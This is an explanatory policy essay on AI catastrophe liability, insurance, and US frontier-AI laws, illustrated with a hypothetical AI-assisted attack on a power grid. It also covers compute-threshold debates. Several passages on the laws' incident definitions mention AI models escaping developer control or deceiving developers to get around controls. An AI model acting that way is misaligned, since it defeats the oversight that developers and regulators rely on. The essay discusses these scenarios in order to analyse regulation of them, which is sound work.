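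Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. A September 2024 newspaper article by Ramakrishnan said detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 they were appearing, and Ramakrishnan wanted independent experts or officials to have the power to check that developers were investigating the risks. Legislatures could also strengthen liability, for instance by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had never employed outside investigators. The two scholars still disagree about whether an official should be able to insist on a safeguard when a company would rather pay for the risk. Given the numbers in the table above, the official should be able to, because a company with limited assets would not pay for most of the risk.

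### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires the industry to buy insurance but caps what it has to pay for an accident.

The operator of a large US nuclear plant now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every US operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors, plus a small surcharge. This brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that amount, and Congress has committed to considering what further help victims need. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. No accident has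 yet required the shared contributions. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

Such a scheme would help the victims of a grid attack if the developer was small. A company worth $10 billion could not pay for a $31 billion loss, while a fund of $16 billion would cover about half of it. But the nuclear fund is that large because the country has more than ninety reactors. Ten AI developers contributing $158 million each would raise only $1.6 billion. To cover the whole loss, they would have to pay about $3 billion each.

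Sharing the cost also weakens deterrence. A developer that pays a tenth of the cost of every large accident, including its own, will take precautions suited to an accident a tenth as costly. But members of a pool have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect their plants and compare safety practices.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because that model treats liability mainly as a way to compensate people. A cap on liability leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which are the ones Weil most wants developers to prevent. Weil adds that nuclear regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system. This is a good reason not to cap a rich developer's liability but a weaker reason not to create a fund, because lawmakers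 could let the fund pay victims quickly and then recover as much as possible from the developer responsible.

### What insurers will cover

Many insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. A single flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

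A few specialist insurers and several start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compete to price AI risk or offer cover for it, according to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI. The post's author works for the last of these start-ups and so has an interest in the market's success. The insurers and start-ups want to help businesses adopt AI with confidence, which is a much smaller task than insuring a developer against a trillion-dollar disaster.

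Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is optimistic because of the history of cyber insurance. In the 2010s insurers were nervous about attacks they could not assess, and measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login became standard. But cyberattacks were frequent enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and could get one only after people had been harmed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more doubtful that insurers can make AI safer. They also note that California's 2025 law on advanced AI, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

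Weil and Arnold (2025) told the experts advising California that insurance would probably not make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the companies were also liable. An insurer pays what its customer owes, so a developer that owes nothing has little reason to buy a policy or to accept an insurer's conditions.

More liability would also make insurance more expensive. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld points out that many accident victims already have health or other insurance. If developers must insure against the same injuries, customers pay twice for overlapping cover, through their own premiums and through higher prices for AI. Strict liability is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough accidents to justify the extra cost. A law limited to catastrophes would duplicate less of this cover, but it would apply to the losses that insurers find hardest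 to price.

### The grid attack under catastrophe liability

Under a strict liability law, the families of the two hundred dead would not have to prove that the model was defective or its developer careless. They would still have to show that the attacker used the model. Punitive damages could make up for cases in which nobody can show this. The law professor Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell have argued that if only one victim in four is likely to win, the award should be four times the harm. For a $31 billion loss, that would be $124 billion, which a developer worth $2 trillion could pay but one worth $10 billion could not. The law would also have to cover lost business and public costs, which ordinary liability mostly leaves out.

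Weil's scheme would have more effect on the smaller developer if less successful attacks came first. Suppose, as before, that one break-in in ten causes a blackout, and that each of the other nine damages some equipment. The developer could pay $10 billion of the $31 billion after a blackout, and courts could spread the remaining $21 billion over the nine lesser cases, at about $2.3 billion each. A $10 billion company could pay that at least once or twice, and courts could base their estimate on a record of real break-ins. The scheme is therefore much more workable for disasters of this size than for human extinction.

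The near miss on the grid would not lead to punitive damages, because Weil's "near-miss" cases require some harm that a court can compensate. The legislature could give the court a case by letting the grid company sue for the cost of repelling the attack.

Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay more after the near miss, without a lawsuit. Suppose the developer has $10 billion of cover and the insurer had put the yearly chance of a grid attack at one in a thousand. The insurer would charge at least $10 million a year for that risk. If the near miss persuaded it that the chance was one in a hundred, it would charge at least $100 million, and the developer could save most of that by improving its safeguards. But the policy or the law would need to require the developer to report near misses to the insurer. An annual policy also does little about a model that anyone can download, because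 the developer could let its cover lapse after a year while copies of the model remained in use.

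## US laws triggered by training compute

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at catastrophes like the grid attack. All three laws cover companies based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold in each is 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach 10^26.

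### Why start with compute

A developer has to reserve and pay for the chips for a large training run, such as ten thousand chips for four months, so it knows before training begins whether it will cross the compute threshold. It does not yet know what the model will be able to do. A compute rule can therefore apply earlier than a rule based on dangerous abilities, which requires testing the model, or a rule based on injuries, which applies only after someone is hurt. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

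A state attorney general enforces the duties, so enforcement also doesn't require a victim. Like the EU's AI Act, the laws are based on how many people one incident could kill or injure, not on each person's small chance of being hurt. The danger must be a "foreseeable and material risk", but the statutes don't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material.

These laws affect few companies, probably not many more than the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted. A hospital that buys a chatbot or a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under these laws, so a badly designed rule would do limited damage to the rest of the economy.

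Training compute is only a proxy for danger, which is the weak point of these laws. California's legislature acknowledged this in its statute, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### From an executive order to three state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

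An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

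Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 put those recommendations into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described the bill as a weaker sequel to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

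New York's RAISE Act lost more through amendment. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the prohibition and follows California's law closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

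Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes beyond the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 had included audits from 2030, to give an AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law left them out.

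### What the laws require

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
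- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The grid attack, with two hundred deaths and about $5 billion in property damage, easily meets the threshold. But a blackout that killed nobody, damaged $900 million of property and cost businesses $20 billion in sales would probably fall below it, because lost sales are not property damage.

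Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, respond when they find them, and protect their models from theft. They must follow that framework and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

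A large developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers models used only inside the company more clearly than the EU's AI Act does.

The states differ mainly on deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
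| Start of safety frameworks | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
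| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

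California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can take evidence of a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains similar protections but lacks this rule on proof. The table's Illinois entries on whistleblowers and penalties come from that version. In both states, employees in other roles must rely on ordinary whistleblower law.

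The penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report an incident, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

### Where the laws still wait for a victim

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the same four events. One is harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. Two others are theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, both of which count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The fourth, the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

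If a criminal group steals a frontier model, the developer does not have to report the theft under this definition until someone has been injured. The EU's Code of Practice gives a signatory five days to report a stolen model. A warning to power companies would be most useful in the days just after a theft. An injury test might make sense for common mishaps, because it spares an agency trivial reports, but thefts of frontier models should be rare. California's whistleblower chapter counts thefts that lead to property damage, but its reporting chapter does not.

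The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If AI agents stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would probably be a separate incident. Sixty deaths from the same flaw, one or two a week, would not qualify either. This limit is easier to defend than the injury test, because slow harm produces victims who can sue along the way and gives officials time to notice a pattern, while a sudden disaster does neither. But the limit also means that the laws do little to address Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, which builds up from many limited harms.

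### How the FRONTIER Act differs

Congress is considering a federal version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. As introduced in July, it would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one was injured. The bill keeps the "single incident" limit but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangerous acts, which the state laws confine to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

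The federal proposal's heavier duties would apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of covering companies based on their research budgets. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion would avoid the heavier state duties but not the federal ones. A company that had spent as much but had no revenue would avoid both.

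A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess any very large developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, whereas an auditor under Illinois law checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. But the bill's definition of adequate is weak, because safeguards need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

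At $10 million per life, the expected loss from the grid attack is about $32 million a year. A model that brought its users $1 billion in benefits would pass that test with no safeguards against the attack. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $16 million in expected losses, so Learned Hand's formula would require it, but the bill's definition would not. The outcome might be better in practice, because a real model poses other risks too and officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Still, it would be more sensible to compare the cost of each safeguard with the risk it removes.

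The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That could become a problem if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Those changes could raise or lower the threshold, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

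### Washington against the states

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws for a year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked for legislation to override those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the effort to override state laws moved to Congress.

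In June 2026, a day after a White House order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

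The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four co-sponsors, two from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out that the sponsors' summary lists all three state laws among those the bill would displace. The post also criticises the sponsors for leaving out the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report a danger to the federal government under the bill, but nothing in it would stop the company from firing them afterwards.

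Senate negotiators have considered stronger measures. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reports on a September plan that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would restore the central idea of SB 1047, and the power to block releases would go beyond anything in the state laws. A revised FRONTIER Act followed in November, and there is an outline for a SAFE AI Act. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

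Supporters of a federal law want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* states. Pritzker, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, replies that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but have been unwilling to. The patchwork is small so far, since the three states share most of their definitions and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three ordinary deadlines. The laws also would let companies satisfy the state reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, although Illinois would accept only one that also required audits.

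A better reason for a federal law is that the federal government could do things a state cannot easily do, such as compare a developer's claims with classified intelligence about attackers. But the FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. If it overrode the state laws immediately, developers' existing duties under California law could end before anything replaced them.

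### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics object that these laws mostly make companies describe what they do. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to say whether and how they managed catastrophic risk. A company could publish a framework that allowed a 1% chance of the grid attack, follow it, and still comply with the law.

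It may also be hard to tell whether a company is following its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public can do little to help because companies' incident reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and California will publish only anonymous yearly totals and similar information.

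Disclosure under these laws is worth more than the criticism suggests. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a large developer can no longer quietly abandon its safety policy, because violating its own framework is now illegal. A published risk assessment could also help victims in court, since a company that has described a danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The state laws do not take away victims' right to sue.

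The penalties are too small to make developers keep these promises. Suppose a developer's framework promises the account monitoring that costs $10 million a year, and the developer quietly abandons it. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, a tenth of one year's savings. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the act would impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, which is closer to the EU's maximum.

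Enforceable promises also give companies a reason to promise little. A developer is less likely to violate its framework if it commits to "appropriate monitoring" than if it commits to monitoring every account for signs of an attack. An auditor under the Illinois law would catch lapses in the specific commitment but might find no violation of the vague one. A minimum standard would solve this problem, but none of the state laws sets one.

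Starting with disclosure was reasonable when, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued, the main task was to find out how large the risks were. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Officials still need information from developers, but they also need the authority to act on it.

### The grid attack under the compute laws

Whether the state laws cover the grid attack depends on how the attacker used the model. Suppose the attacker ran the operation personally and asked the model for one email or one piece of code at a time. A human was then in charge throughout, the attack involved no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model did not escape anyone's control. On a plain reading, this is not a catastrophic risk in any of the three states, even though two hundred people died. The developer's framework would not have to address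 it, and the developer would not have to report it.

That result is strange for laws about catastrophe. The vetoed SB 1047 would have avoided it, because it covered models that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act might treat help with such an attack as help with a cyber weapon, but it does not define "cyber weapon".

If the attacker gave an AI agent the goal of shutting down the grid and left it to work, this would look much more like a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The developer might still argue that the attacker supervised the agent by choosing the target and checking on progress. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test makes this scenario plausible.

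In that case, a large developer would have had to explain in its framework how it assessed and reduced the risk, and to summarise the results by the time it released the model. Once all three laws apply, it would have 15 days after discovering its model's role to tell California, and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois. If the power was still off and lives were in danger, it would have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A state could fine the developer for missing a deadline or breaking its own framework, but the families would receive nothing under these laws.

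None of the three states would require a report of the near miss, regardless of how the attacker used the model, unless the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth part of the definition describes. The other three parts don't apply because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act might require a report, because large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models as well as incidents. A near miss that showed a model could take down a grid would be good evidence of such a risk. The Senate plan could go further and let the government block the release of a more capable successor.

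These laws would not help if an attacker used a model trained just below the compute threshold. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under any of them, even if its model was just as good at breaking into control systems as one above the threshold.

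## How well training compute tracks danger

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it are much more likely to be dangerous than those below it. Supporters and critics of the EU and US thresholds have argued about this since 2024, mostly without knowing how much compute was used to train the leading models. In December 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that most of the models it released that year fell below the US threshold.

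### Estimating training compute

Outsiders usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*.

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

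*6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations*.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25.

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so the estimate should count only the parameters that the token passes through. The formula leaves out later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. California's statute and a recital of the EU's AI Act both count that later training, and the recital also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data.

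### The arguments of 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter. Their argument depends on a chain of correlations. More compute usually reduces a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. A model with lower loss usually has more abilities, and a model with more abilities can usually do more damage. None of these correlations is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

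Heim and Koessler still preferred training compute to the alternatives for practical reasons. A developer knows early how much compute a model will use, and a cloud company can check the amount without seeing the model. A developer that cuts compute to evade the rule gets a worse model unless it also improves its methods. The threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, and for 10^25 about $7 million.

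They wanted the threshold to decide only which models deserve a closer look. Test results should then determine what safeguards a model needs. The EU already treats online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, whatever those turn out to be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The EU and state laws mostly follow this advice, since models that exceed the threshold face duties to assess and report rather than a ban.

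In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". Hooker argued that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Better data and training methods were also letting small models outperform large ones.

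One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. A model with fewer parameters doesn't always use less training compute, because it can train on much more text, but Llama 3 8B did use less. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch's figure for Llama 3 8B is 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as many.

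Other writers took positions in between. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepted a threshold as a way to get four big companies to talk to the government, but expected it to fail as the basis for costly duties. In response to doubts about size, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

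Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had misunderstood what a first filter is for. But both sides accepted that compute was an imperfect measure of risk and that better algorithms would weaken it. They disagreed mainly about how fast the link between compute and risk would change. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, while Hooker thought it was already changing too fast for any fixed compute threshold to work.

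### More ability from less computation

A disclosure by Anthropic is the best evidence so far on how well training compute tracks danger. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the December 4 statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. The models below that level include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research.

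A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the word "most" in the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations in training. If even one did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the state laws. But the duty to publish a risk assessment at release would not apply to its models below that threshold, however capable they were.

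There is also evidence that a very large training run doesn't guarantee the best model. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, while GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as the smaller model and reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

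As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that number as a threshold, would take 1.25 × 10^25 by October 2026, one-eighth of the threshold.

Small developers may benefit less from this progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, companies with little compute will catch up more slowly than the leaders' efficiency gains suggest. That supports having a compute threshold,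 though not necessarily at 10^26 operations.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8 × 10^23 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on that text and nine trillion other tokens, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Together, the two steps use 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

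Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the EU could classify a distilled model by evidence other than training compute, such as its benchmark scores. American states have no equivalent. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but lawmakers removed that provision. CSIS thinks a law that names distillation could miss small, powerful models made with other techniques.

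A student model needs a capable teacher model, whose developer may well be covered by a compute threshold. This is a good defense of thresholds when one company owns both models. If another company collects the teacher's outputs and trains the student, the teacher's developer has no control over the student.

Another problem is whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommended ignoring training after the main run, because it typically added about 1 percent to the main run's compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. That advice is now badly out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which are among the skills that matter most for a cyberattack. The laws are right to count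 it, but doing so would not bring most of Anthropic's 2026 models above the American threshold, because according to backslashN the company's figures already include it.

### Compute spent when a model is used

A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it reason for longer or try a task many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it.

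Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on the British government's small-network test give an idea of the effect. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

*1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 percent*.

An attacker with a moderately good model and enough money for ten attempts could therefore do nearly as well on that test as one with a model that always succeeds. Against a real company, however, the first failure might alert the defenders. Extra spending also helps most with models that are only somewhat behind the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a model as weak as GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

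Lawmakers cannot easily add the computation used to run a model to the threshold, because it depends on what each user does. Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of a model's original training, so someone who downloads a model can adapt it to a harmful purpose without a large training run.

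### Small biological models

Specialised biological models are the clearest case of danger that doesn't depend on large amounts of training compute. They learn from genetic or protein sequences and could help design medicines or, if misused, pathogens. Epoch searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. The protein model ESM3, released in 2024, was trained with about 10^24.

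American officials have recognised this by setting separate compute thresholds for biological models. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes one of 10^23 operations in Biden's executive order and one of 10^24 in a Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI. The three state laws have no such threshold. Lowering their general threshold would not help by itself, because they cover only models trained on broad data and suited to many tasks. The EU's systemic-risk rules are also limited to general-purpose models. Biological models therefore need a separate rule, whichever side is right about chatbots and coding agents.

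For general-purpose models, the evidence mostly supports Hooker's doubts about the threshold figure, since 10^26 operations became outdated within about three years. It also mostly supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute can help regulators rule out the great majority of models, because nothing disclosed so far suggests that a general-purpose model trained with, say, 10^23 operations can match the leading models.

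### How many models are above each line

In May 2026, CSIS, citing Epoch, counted three models above the American line of 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch's published figures only partly agree. Its list of models above 10^25, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on it. The list puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 above it.

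| Model | Epoch's estimate (operations) | Quality of the estimate | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | Above | Below |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Above | Probably below |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Above | Uncertain |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Above | Above |

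These estimates also put three models above 10^26 operations, including Grok 4, but they are not the same three. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so that total is uncertain. Neither count includes the leading models of late 2026, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those exceed the American threshold.

Estimates of training compute are very uncertain because most developers keep the figures secret. In its main database, Epoch AI expects "confident" estimates to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 10^26, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24, below both thresholds, to 3 × 10^27, above both.

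When a company discloses too little about a model, Epoch sometimes estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. In checks against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than 4 for one Chinese model. They are useful for counting models, but they are not evidence that compute predicts ability, because the method assumes it does.

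Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. With less than a month until 2027, the publicly known number is far below even the low scenario. Secrecy could explain much of the gap, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some developers also achieved more with smaller training runs than forecasters expected.

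The number of covered models could still rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models (range 103 to 306) would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26.

Developers know how much compute they used to train their models, so the laws can work without outside estimates. But compliance is hard to check. If an American company publishes no risk assessment for a powerful new model, the public can't tell whether the model is below the compute threshold or the company is breaking the law.

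### Harmless models above the line and dangerous ones below

A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers models that pose little risk, and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. The EU's threshold can be over-inclusive, as with GPT-4, which was trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute. It was the leading model in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier. A company that released an equivalent model today would have to notify the European Commission and then argue that the model lacked high-impact capabilities. The American threshold can be under-inclusive, as with the Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

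Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute rules will always make both mistakes. They also worry that developers will stop training just short of the compute threshold to avoid regulation, which could leave their models more error-prone.

Lowering the compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Suppose the duties cost $1 million a year for each model and, for a model capable of helping with the grid attack, halve the expected loss, saving $16 million a year. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile if more than one in sixteen of the newly covered models has that ability. If the harm is severe enough, a rule can be right even when most of the models it covers are harmless.

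But this calculation assumes that the regulator can examine every model properly. If the EU had to supervise 165 models with only the 36 officials it had in August 2026, each official would be responsible for four or five. Covering too many models can therefore reduce protection, because officials who spend their time on old models might miss a dangerous new one.

### Changing the number

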